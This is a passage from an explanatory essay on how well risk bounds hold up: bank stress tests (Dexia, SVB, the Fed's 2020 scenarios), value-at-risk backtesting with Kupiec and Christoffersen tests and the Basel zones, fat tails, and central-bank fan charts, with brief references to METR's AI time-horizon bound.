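Greek bonds had reached that rating by the time the results came out. In March 2012, Greece's private bondholders gave up 53.5% of the face value of their bonds. The calculation spreads the cost of a possible default over all the outcomes, including those in which Greece pays in full. This is reasonable for estimating an expected loss, but a stress test is meant to show what happens if the bad outcome occurs. The EBA wrote that its approach matched the EU's commitment to prevent a member state from defaulting. Including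 a Greek default in the scenario would have suggested that the supervisors did not believe their own governments.

The tests were even more lenient about funding. Banks borrow much of their money for short periods and have to keep renewing the loans. CEBS did not test whether they could. In 2011 the EBA's scenario raised the 90 banks' borrowing costs by a total of €352 billion, but assumed that lenders would always renew at some price. About 58% of the banks' borrowing from other banks and the markets was due by the end of 2012.

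Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments, did very well in this test. Dexia (2011) reported €17.0 billion of core tier 1 capital, mainly shareholders' money, against €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1%. In the adverse scenario the ratio fell to 10.4%, more than twice the 5% pass mark. Only eight banks finished higher, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. Less than three months later, governments broke Dexia up, and Belgium paid €4 billion for the Belgian part.

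Dexia's total assets were about €567 billion, and its capital was about 3% of them. Its risk-weighted capital ratio was four times as high because lending to governments carried little or no risk weight. Dexia also relied on short-term borrowing to fund long-term loans and bonds. In the summer of 2011, worry about government debt was enough, without a recession, to make investors stop renewing their short-term loans to Dexia.

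A European Commission spokesperson defended the test, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), by arguing that Dexia's trouble did not reflect badly on it because the markets for government debt had deteriorated since July. The argument has some merit, because the EBA had warned in July that a worsening debt crisis could affect both the cost and the availability of funding. But that warning also means the supervisors had identified the danger that caused Dexia to fail and left it out of the calculation that decided which banks passed.

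That autumn EU governments agreed to a tougher standard. National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011) explains that banks had to hold extra capital to reflect the market prices of their government bonds, and to reach a core tier 1 ratio of 9% by June 2012. The standard addressed banks' bond holdings more than their funding. A separate international rule, phased in from 2015, requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

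### The 2020 recession

In the scenario the Fed published in February 2020, unemployment rose from 3.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2021. Actual unemployment reached 14.7% that April. Output fell by about 9% in the first half of 2020, slightly more than the 8.5% in the scenario. Yet none of the large banks failed, and their combined capital ratio rose from about 12% at the end of 2019 to about 13% a year later.

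Government support is the main reason. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for several months, sent most adults $1,200 and made forgivable loans to small businesses. Households' disposable income rose over the year, although millions of people had lost their jobs. Borrowers with federally backed mortgages could postpone their payments, and the Fed bought bonds on a huge scale and promised to support corporate borrowing. House prices, which fell by 28% in the scenario, rose by around 10%. By December unemployment had fallen to 6.7%.

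Unemployment, the most closely watched variable, went far beyond the worst case, but each extra point did much less damage than in an ordinary recession. Banks' losses depend on whether borrowers can pay, and unemployment no longer predicted that well.

In June 2020 the Fed tried to estimate what would happen if government support proved insufficient. It ran three additional scenarios, each named after the shape of its recovery, that left out the stimulus payments and the expanded unemployment benefits.

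| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Lowest combined capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original, February 2020 | 10% | 9.9% |
| Quick recovery ("V") | 19.5% | 9.5% |
| Slow recovery ("U") | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Second downturn ("W") | 16% | 7.7% |

The scenario with the highest unemployment was the mildest of the three for the banks, because the recovery came quickly. Peak unemployment alone is therefore a poor measure of a scenario's severity. Loan losses in the new scenarios ranged from $560 billion to $700 billion. Most banks stayed well capitalised in the two slower recoveries, but the Fed said that several, which it did not name, would come close to the minimum capital level.

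These estimates suggest that the banking system as a whole might have survived without the extra benefits and payments, though some banks would have been in difficulty. But the estimates come from loss models run in conditions those models had never covered, and nobody can observe how the banks would have done without that support.

The Fed responded by stopping the large banks' share buybacks, capping their dividends and testing them again in December. It used the original February scenario to set their individual capital requirements, even though the real economy had already become worse than that scenario.

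### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. Duration measures how sensitive a bond portfolio is to interest rates, and a portfolio with a duration of six years loses roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise.

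The Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4.5% by the following February. By the end of 2022, the bonds SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than the value in its accounts, while its entire equity was about $16 billion. Accounting rules kept this loss out of SVB's capital, so it still reported a common equity ratio of about 12%, much like Dexia.

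On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. About 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so most of its customers had good reason to withdraw their money.

SVB had never taken the Fed's stress test, and its first was due in 2024. According to the Fed's April 2023 review of its own supervision, which Barr led, this was because Congress and the Fed had relaxed the rules in 2018 and 2019. Under the relaxed rules, banks of SVB's size took the test only every other year and had a long transition after they grew into that category.

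Testing SVB earlier would probably not have helped. In the Fed's 2022 scenario, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, so SVB's bonds would have gained value and the bank would most likely have passed. The scenario did not include the rise in rates that followed. By contrast, the 1992 law behind OFHEO's test had required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to withstand large moves in interest rates both up and down.

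SVB's own models covered rising rates and, according to the Fed's review, had shown the bank repeatedly exceeding its internal limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In 2022 its managers changed the models' assumptions, which made the risk look smaller, and removed hedges that would have protected the bank as rates rose. Supervisors identified some of these weaknesses but were slow to force a correction. A better scenario from the Fed might have made the danger harder to ignore, but managers or supervisors would still have had to act on it.

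After the failure, the government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, and the Fed offered banks loans against their bonds at face value. In July 2023 regulators proposed that banks with more than $100 billion of assets count unrealised losses on some of their bonds when they calculate capital. The Fed tested a scenario with rising rates in its 2024 exploratory analysis, but the scenario that sets capital requirements still assumes that long-term rates will fall.

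### What stress tests found before other crises

Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often stress tests mislead. *Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) looked at a larger sample of 43 banking crises in 30 countries since 1974. Few of those crises had a real stress test beforehand, so Alfaro and Drehmann simulated one for each. They built a simple model that predicted economic growth from past growth, using only data from before the crisis. They then applied a shock equal to the model's largest past overestimate of growth, starting a year before the crisis, and compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one.

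| Crises | Number | Simulated stress milder than the real event |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

Scenarios based on a country's own history did worst after good years, when a warning would have been most useful. Alfaro and Drehmann also found that the statistical relationship in the model broke down around the time of 28 of the 43 crises, a problem that choosing a larger shock would not have fixed.

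The simulated tests were cruder than a supervisor's, which may use hundreds of equations and a good deal of judgement. They also left out the damage that banking crises do to the economy, which the real events include. Many supervisors' models leave it out too, so the comparison is a fair criticism of the models, but it probably exaggerates how far a thoughtful supervisor would have fallen short.

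Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, report that they know of no stress test of a whole banking system that identified the build-up of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. They quote the IMF's assessment of Iceland from 19 August 2008, in which "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Iceland's three largest banks collapsed seven weeks later.

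Part of their explanation is that risk is hardest to see when it is greatest. In a credit boom, borrowers repay, property prices rise and banks report good profits, so every number that goes into the test looks healthy. The people running the test are also reluctant to believe in a disaster. Before 2007, the gap between two interest rates that indicates how far banks trust each other was usually 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but it later rose above 3 points. A supervisor who had proposed that figure in 2006 would have struggled to be taken seriously.

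New products make this worse, because their data include no bad years. Borio and colleagues tested a set of securities backed by mortgages and other loans as many banks did before the crisis, treating them as corporate bonds with the same credit rating. They applied the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression, and a severe fall in prices. The real losses were still much worse than in the test for every rating except the highest.

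Borio and colleagues think stress tests work better once a crisis has begun, as in the American test of 2009, because by then the weaknesses are visible and banks are in no position to argue. For calmer times, they suggest making scenarios harsher when credit and property prices have risen unusually fast. Their verdict on the tests before 2008 is based on what the three of them had seen as experienced central-bank economists, not on a systematic count. It could also miss successes, since a country that fixed its banks in time because of a test would have had no crisis to study. But they were well placed to hear of such a case, and the crisis reached many countries that had run stress tests.

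### The reply that a scenario is not a forecast

Supervisors' standard answer is that scenarios are meant for deciding how much capital banks should have, not for predicting what will happen. CEBS made this point repeatedly in its 2010 report. Frame and colleagues accept a version of it even for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They argue that the fact that house prices fell by more than 11% helps explain why the companies failed but does not by itself show that the test was flawed, because holding enough capital to survive anything might cost more than it was worth.

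| Case | In the scenario | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | House prices down 11% | Down almost 18%, with much of the fall after September 2008 | Government takeover |
| Irish banks, 2010 | Output down 2.1%, bond rate 6.7% | Output did better, bond rate about 9% | Bailout |
| Dexia, 2011 | Recession, dearer funding | Output grew in 2011, lenders withdrew | Break-up |
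| Large US banks, 2020 | Unemployment of 10% | 14.7% | Survived, with heavy government support |
| SVB, 2023 | Falling interest rates (SVB not tested) | Rates up by more than 4 points | Failure |

In 2020, US unemployment rose almost five percentage points above the level in the scenario, and American banks still had enough capital. This is good evidence for the supervisors, but the government provided so much support that we can tell little about whether the capital would have been enough without it.

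The reply hardly applies to the other rows. In each of them, the companies got into trouble while the economy was doing better than in the scenario. The supervisors misjudged the companies more than the economy. OFHEO wrongly predicted that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive its scenario, and both became insolvent before that scenario had played out.

A supervisor could fairly point out that the European tests were never presented as covering a loss of funding, and that SVB took no test at all. But the European tests also had a public purpose. National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* describes the 2011 exercise as intended to restore confidence in the banks tested. Supervisors who publish a pass to reassure people can't easily complain when people are reassured about more than the test covered.

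Supervisors could also check the predictions they do make without waiting for a disaster that matches the scenario. Frame and colleagues did this by putting actual house prices into OFHEO's model and comparing the defaults it predicted with those that occurred. The Fed could do the same each year with the actual path of the economy and the banks' actual losses. OFHEO's model was already predicting too few defaults between 2002 and 2006, when the errors were small and there was still time to correct them. This check would not have exposed the funding risk that the stress test missed at Dexia, and in 2020 it would have made the Fed's loss models look too pessimistic, more because of Congress's actions than the banks'.

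## How a tail bound is tested by counting breaches

Supervisors can rarely check a severe scenario against events, because economies seldom follow one. Banks with large trading businesses also state a more modest worst case every day, called value-at-risk (VaR), and know by the next evening whether losses stayed within it. VaR is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100.

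In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, Jorion (2009) calls it a misconception to read value at risk (VaR) as the worst possible loss. With about 250 trading days in a year, losses should exceed an accurate daily 99% VaR two or three times.

Many banks calculate VaR by replaying recent history. They take today's holdings, work out what they would have gained or lost on each of, say, the past 500 days, and rank the results. The 99% VaR is then roughly the fifth-largest loss. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that three of the five large US banks it studied used this method, and that the banks' histories ran from one to five years. After a long calm period, a VaR calculated this way will be low.

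A backtest compares each day's VaR with that day's profit or loss. VaR assumes that the bank holds the same positions all day, but the actual result includes trades made during the day and sometimes fees from customers. If a bank earns $3 million in fees and loses $12 million on its positions, its net loss is $9 million, which does not appear to breach a $10 million VaR. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, now excludes fees from the comparison. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* requires banks to count breaches twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if their positions had stayed fixed, and to use the higher count.

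### Testing the number of breaches

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of whether a bank has had too many or too few breaches. It can be written as

K = 2 × [(T − x) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) + x × ln(q / p)]

Here T is the number of days, x is the number of breaches, p is the bank's claimed breach rate (0.01 for a 99% VaR), q is the observed rate, x/T, and ln is the natural logarithm. K is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. An accurate model gives a K above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so statisticians commonly reject a model whose K exceeds that value.

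Over 250 days, five breaches give a K of 2.0, six give 3.6 and seven give 5.5. A bank could therefore have six breaches, more than twice the expected number, without failing the test.

A year of data is often too little to expose a bad model. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's finding that if a bank's 99% VaR actually held only 97% of the time, the test would catch it in just 65% of one-year samples. Two years of data would raise that to about 90%, but the bank could have been short of capital throughout. That difference in coverage matters because, if trading results follow the bell curve, a 97% VaR is about 20% smaller than a 99% VaR.

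### Testing whether breaches cluster

Four breaches spread over a year are less worrying than four in one week. If a breach today makes one tomorrow more likely, the bank's VaR has not kept up with the market, and the bank may have to absorb several large losses before it can raise more capital.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, developed a test for this. Sort each day by whether it was a breach and whether the day before was a breach:

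- n00 is the number of quiet days that followed a quiet day
- n01 is the number of breaches that followed a quiet day
- n10 is the number of quiet days that followed a breach
- n11 is the number of breaches that followed a breach

Then let a be the breach rate on days after a quiet day, n01 / (n00 + n01), and b the breach rate on days after a breach, n11 / (n10 + n11). Let r be the breach rate over all these days together. The test statistic is

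C = 2 × [n00 × ln((1 − a) / (1 − r)) + n01 × ln(a / r) + n10 × ln((1 − b) / (1 − r)) + n11 × ln(b / r)]

Any term with a count of zero drops out. If a breach makes no difference to the next day, a and b should be about the same and C should be near zero. The usual cut-off is again 3.84. The sum of K and C tests the number and timing of breaches jointly, with a cut-off of 5.99.

If a bank has four breaches in 250 days, and they fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year, the breach rate is 0.4% after a day without a breach and 75% after a day with one.

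| Timing of the four breaches | K (number) | C (clustering) | K + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four days in a row | 0.8 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Kupiec's test cannot distinguish these two banks, while Christoffersen's clearly rejects the second. But Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so a bank with a breach every other day for two weeks could pass it. Later tests use the time between breaches instead.

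### The Basel zones

Since the late 1990s, international rules have tied a bank's capital requirement to its count of breaches. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into zones by how many times they breached their 99% VaR in the past 250 days. An accurate model would produce 2.5 breaches on average over that period. A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone (now called amber), and one with ten or more is in the red zone.

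The Committee chose these limits by calculating how often models of different quality would land in each zone.

| How often the VaR really holds | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time by chance. A 98% model, which is breached twice as often as it should be, stays green about 44% of the time. Moving the limit would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. If the yellow zone began at seven breaches, an accurate model would enter it 1.4% of the time, but the 98% model would stay green 76% of the time.

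Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital for market risk was usually three times its average VaR over the past 60 days, calculated for a ten-day loss. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at the fifth breach, 3.85 at the ninth and 4 at the tenth. A bank with an average ten-day VaR of $100 million would need $300 million of capital in the green zone, $340 million after five breaches and $400 million in the red zone. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now applies multipliers of 1.5 to 2 to a different measure of risk, but the largest increase is still one third.

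Five breaches in 250 days suggest a VaR that holds 98% of the time. On a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.13 times the 98% loss, so the first step raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 (3 × 1.13, rounded). The Committee warned that the gap between the two losses would be wider if extreme losses were more common than the bell curve implies.

In the yellow zone, a bank could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound, for example by tracing the breaches to unexpected volatility. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic. The Committee allowed one rare exception, for a sudden and lasting change in how markets behave, because ten breaches with a single cause are weaker evidence of a bad model than ten with separate causes.

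### Six American banks in 1998

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first study to compare large banks' own VaR figures with their daily results. It used confidential data from six large US banks, mostly covering January 1998 to March 2000. Across 3,640 daily results, losses should have breached a 99% VaR about 36 times, but they did so only 16 times. One bank had no breaches.

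However, 14 of the 16 breaches came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The breach rate was 3.6% in those three months and about 0.06% the rest of the time, so the banks were far too cautious in calm markets and not cautious enough in the crisis. The losses were also large, exceeding VaR at one bank by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of its daily results over three breaches.

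The breach dates were visibly clustered, but Christoffersen's test found significant clustering at only two banks because few of the breaches fell on consecutive days.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also tried a simple formula that used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its current positions, and raised its estimate of volatility after large swings. Its breach rate was still close to 1%, and its worst breaches were about the same size as the banks'. At four of the five banks that had breaches, the formula's VaR rose 80% to 250% during the crisis, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. The banks' models covered thousands of market prices in detail but were slow to adjust when all of them became more volatile.

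Banks' VaRs looked cautious in calm markets partly because fees were counted as trading profits. Some banks also added up the VaRs of separate trading businesses, as if all of them would have their worst day at once. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, adds that supervisors required more capital from a bank with too many breaches but did not penalise a bank with too few.

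### The 2007–08 crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their five banks had almost no breaches from the early 2000s until June 2007. During the crisis, three of the banks breached their 99% VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. VaR took months to adjust to changes in the market.

Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had breach rates not significantly different from 1%, because years with too few breaches offset the many breaches during the crisis. A supervisor who checked only the long-run average would have passed those four banks, although all five failed the tests for clustering.

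UBS, a Swiss bank, had 29 breaches in 2007, according to Jorion. Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reports that 16 of them came in the third quarter and were the bank's first since 1998. Like other banks, UBS had treated top-rated mortgage securities as ordinary corporate bonds, so its model did not predict the losses. The breaches did show that the model was flawed, but the bank lost $19 billion on mortgage securities that year.

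Lehman Brothers reported three breaches of a 95% VaR in that same quarter, almost exactly the number an accurate model should produce. It went bankrupt a year later. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that breach counts could not predict which banks would fail. Failure is hard to predict from breach counts because VaR covers a day's trading losses, and Lehman could also fail because lenders stopped funding it.

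### "25-standard deviation moves"

In August 2007, a hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." One commentator took this to mean an event expected once in 100,000 years.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often large daily losses should occur under a bell curve. A loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years, a loss of eight less than once in the age of the universe, and a loss of 25 about once in 10^135 years. They concluded that Goldman had been either incredibly unlucky or incompetent, and strongly implied it was incompetence.

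A defender of Goldman could reply that real markets have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are more common than on a bell curve. Dowd and colleagues dismiss this in a footnote because even a probability 10^100 times higher would still be negligible, but fat tails can raise the probability by much more than that. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, a 25-standard-deviation loss occurs about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be extraordinary unless volatility had risen. Either way, Goldman had measured its standard deviations with the wrong model, so the reply explains the losses but does not justify the bound.

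Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes a similar argument about Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, whose partners spoke of a "10 sigma" (10-standard-deviation) event. Suppose you give a fat-tailed curve only a one in 10 billion chance of being right and the bell curve the rest. Suppose also that a 10-sigma loss has a 1 in 100,000 chance under the fat-tailed curve. Its chance under the bell curve is about 8 in 10^24. After one such loss, the odds are more than 100 million to one in favour of the fat-tailed curve. A loss that is practically impossible under a model is therefore overwhelming evidence against the model, even for someone who was almost certain it was right.

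### March 2020 and regulatory relief

When markets fell at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, several large banks had enough breaches within weeks to leave the green zone. This can happen even to a bank with a reasonable model. If results follow a bell curve and volatility suddenly doubles while VaR stays the same, a 99% VaR will hold on only 88% of days, and the bank should expect five breaches in about two months.

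Regulators did not want capital requirements to rise when banks needed to keep trading and lending. In April the European Central Bank offset the increase from breaches by lowering a part of the multiplier that supervisors set at their discretion. British regulators let banks offset the increase by reducing other capital held for market risk. In June the European Union changed its law to let supervisors disregard breaches in 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a bank's model.

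The relief fits the exception that the Basel Committee allowed in 1996, and it avoided penalising many banks for a single shock. But 1998 and 2007 had already shown that VaR fails mainly when markets become turbulent. If supervisors leave out those days, they mostly count days on which even a poor model would do well. They could have lowered the capital charge while keeping the breaches in the record.

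FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* describes the same complaint from risk managers at European banks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They thought it unfair that breaches caused by the war could raise their capital requirements.

### The size of a breach

As with METR's estimate, a count of breaches ignores how large they are, and banks can take large risks that VaR leaves out. For example, a trade that loses $100 million on 0.8% of days and otherwise breaks even has a 99% VaR of zero, because the loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days. Banks take similar risks when they sell some options and credit derivatives, which insure the buyer against rare events.

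Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst days, for example the worst 1%. For the imaginary trade, 0.8 percentage points of that 1% bring a loss of $100 million and the other 0.2 bring no loss, so the expected shortfall is

(0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $0) / 1 = $80 million

Under expected shortfall, the trade can no longer look free of risk, and the measure doubles if the possible loss doubles. The Basel Committee now uses expected shortfall at the 97.5% level to set capital, but still checks the models by counting breaches of a 99% VaR.

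Expected shortfall is harder to check than VaR because every day can be counted as a breach of VaR or not, but only the breaches show the average loss beyond it. There are two or three breaches a year at 99% and about six at 97.5%. One huge loss can dominate the average, and a dangerous trade can look safe in a year without one. The forecast also changes daily, so a tester has to compare each breach's loss with that day's forecast before combining the results.

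O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall from banks' past results. Their estimates were fairly close to the average loss beyond VaR before the crisis but too low during it, when they would have been most useful. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that banks record their whole forecast distribution each day so that testers can check every result, not just the breaches.

### When there are few outcomes

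Suppose a bound has held in every one of n independent trials. Its true breach rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n, and the usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a breach, the breach rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After a year of 250 trading days without one, it could be as high as 1.2%, which is slightly too high to support a 99% VaR. The table shows how many trials without a breach would be enough for different bounds.

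| Bound | Clean trials needed | With one outcome per trading day | With one outcome per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 3 months | 59 years |
| 97.5% | 119 | 6 months | 119 years |
| 99% | 299 | 14 months | 299 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 12 years | 2,995 years |
| 99.98% | 14,978 | 60 years | 14,978 years |

Supporting a 99% bound takes 299 trials with no breaches, or 473 with one. Central banks collect outcomes slowly because they publish forecast ranges only a few times a year, and METR's six-month 97.5% bound on AI time horizons would need about 60 years of results without a breach.

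For a one-off bound, n is 1 and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, so a bound that holds could still have come from a method that fails 19 times in 20. A breach is more informative, because a sound 99% bound should fail only once in 100 times. Pooling the bound with others made by the same method gives more trials only if the outcomes are independent.

Even thousands of trials can give a misleading breach rate if conditions change. Before the third quarter of 2007, UBS had gone more than 2,000 trading days without a breach. The 3/n rule would put its breach rate below 0.15%, but in that quarter the rate was about 25%. The earlier days came mostly from calmer markets, so they were not a fair sample of what followed. Kupiec's test would have rejected the VaR long before then because it had too few breaches, but the Basel zones treat zero breaches as a good result.

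Banks nevertheless state yearly loss bounds at very high confidence levels. Deutsche Bank reported that it needed €13,611 million of capital at the end of 2007 to cover its losses over a year with 99.98% confidence. Jorion doubts that anyone could know this figure to within several billion euros. No bank has the 14,978 years of results needed to test such a bound by counting breaches, so the figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the loss distribution.

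*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) shows how much the assumed shape of a distribution matters, using 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index of American shares. A bell curve fitted to those returns implies a one-day fall of more than 10% about once in 270 trillion years, although the data include a fall of about 13% in March 2020. Without assuming a bell curve, the strongest limit the paper derives is that a one-day fall of more than 20% happens no more than about once in 12 years.

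## Central banks' forecast ranges and how often outcomes fell inside them

Some central banks have attached probabilities to their forecasts for decades. In the 1990s the Bank of England began publishing fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes around a central forecast for a variable such as inflation. The range widens further into the future, so the chart looks like an open fan.

### How the Bank of England built a fan chart

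The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets Britain's main interest rate, approves a three-year forecast every quarter. The forecast's fan chart starts from the path the Committee considers most likely. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (August 2021) projected that inflation would rise to 4% at the end of 2021, then fall to 3.3% by the third quarter of 2022 and 1.9% two years later.

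Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), explains that to set the fan's width, staff began with the Bank's own forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Committee could then widen or narrow the fan if it thought the outlook unusually uncertain or unusually clear, though it rarely did. It more often added a skew, for example by stretching the upper side of the fan if it thought inflation was more likely to end up above the central path than below it.

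The shape underneath is a two-piece normal distribution, as Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*. This is two halves of different bell curves, joined at the most likely value. If σ₁ is the standard deviation of the lower half and σ₂ that of the upper half, then

chance of an outcome above the most likely value = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

mean = most likely value + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

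Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, σ₁ is 1 point and σ₂ is 1.5 points. Inflation then has a 60% chance of exceeding 2%, and the mean forecast is 2.4%.

Finally, the Bank coloured in the bands. The darkest band, in the middle, should contain the outcome 30% of the time. Each of the two pairs of lighter bands around it adds another 30%, so the whole fan should contain the outcome 90% of the time. For a fan centred on 2%, with no skew and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ranges would be:

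| Share of outcomes expected inside | Range for inflation |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.7% to 3.3% |
| 90% | −0.5% to 4.5% |

The other 10% of outcomes could fall anywhere outside the fan. The Bank drew no bands there, so the chart didn't show how much less likely 11% inflation was than 5%. The 90% also applies to each quarter separately, so the chance that inflation stays inside the fan for three whole years is lower.

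The Bank's August 2021 forecast was also conditional on several assumptions: that its interest rate would follow the path implied by financial markets, that the government would stick to its announced tax and spending plans, that energy prices would follow futures markets for six months and then stay flat, and that widespread Covid restrictions would not return. The Committee did not necessarily believe all of its assumptions. Bernanke gives the example of February 2021, when the Bank forecast high unemployment because the government had not yet announced an extension of its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whose jobs were on hold. Most people expected the extension, so the fan for unemployment was centred on a path that few of them would have forecast.

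These conditions make it hard to say what the 90% meant. Taken literally, it applied only if interest rates and energy prices followed the assumed paths, which they almost never do. But the Bank based the fan's width on past forecast errors, which included the effects of past surprises in interest rates and energy prices. The fan therefore already allowed for the usual departures from those paths, so the Bank could not fairly excuse every miss by pointing to a failed condition.

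### Ranges taken only from past errors

The Fed uses a simpler method, which its economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip set out in 2007. They collected about two decades of forecasts from several sources, including Fed staff, the Congressional Budget Office and private economists, and calculated the typical error for each variable and horizon. Their measure was the root mean squared error:

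RMSE = √(average of the squared errors)

The Fed publishes a range of one root mean squared error on either side of its policymakers' median projection. Squaring gives large errors more weight. If errors follow a bell curve and the future resembles the past, about 70% of outcomes should fall inside the range.

Nobody adjusts these ranges by judgement, and an outsider with the same data can reproduce them. According to Bernanke, the European Central Bank's fan charts are also symmetrical and based on past errors. Ranges built this way have the same weakness as VaR calculated from recent history. In June 2021 the median Fed policymaker expected consumer prices to rise by 2.1% over 2022, with a published error range of about one percentage point either side, but prices rose by nearly 6%.

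Bernanke compared the typical errors of six central banks in forecasting inflation a year ahead:

| Central bank | RMSE, 2015–19 (points) | RMSE, mid-2021 to late 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

Sweden's central bank had the smallest errors in the first period and the largest in the second. If it had based its ranges on 2015–19, it would have published the narrowest ones just before its worst misses. A longer history helps because it is more likely to include bad years, but inflation had not risen like this in the previous two decades.

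The ranges also widen too late. The Bank of England's root mean square error for inflation a year ahead was 2.4 percentage points over 2015–25, four times the figure for 2015–19 alone. A forecast range based on the full period would be about four times as wide as one based on 2015–19, but it would come after the inflation it should have allowed for.

### Checking the coverage

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fell in each band of the fan chart. Out of 40 forecasts, about 12 outcomes should fall in the darkest band, 12 in each of the two pairs of lighter bands, and four outside the fan.

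A count of outcomes inside the 90% band can look fine even when the forecasts are biased. If inflation ended above the central path every time but never left the fan, no outcome would count as a miss. Statisticians therefore also calculate the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell, which they call the probability integral transform:

z = forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the actual one

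In the example centred on 2%, inflation of 3.5% is one standard deviation above the centre, so the outcome fell at the 84th percentile (z = 0.84). Over many well-calibrated forecasts, these percentiles should be evenly spread, with a tenth of outcomes below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. The fans are too narrow if the percentiles pile up at both ends, and too wide if they bunch in the middle. If most are near one end, the forecasts are biased.

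Both checks are weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts overlap. A three-year forecast made in August 2021 and one made that November share 11 of their 12 quarters, so an energy shock in 2022 would make both inaccurate. Annual inflation rates overlap too, since each quarter's rate includes three of the four quarterly price changes in the previous quarter's rate.

A simple model shows how much information this costs. Suppose the error in a forecast h quarters ahead is the sum of h independent surprises, one for each quarter. Errors from two successive forecasts then have a correlation of (h − 1)/h, and for estimating the average error,

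effective number of forecasts ≈ actual number / h

| Horizon | Forecasts in ten years | Worth about this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 40 | 10 |
| Two years | 40 | 5 |
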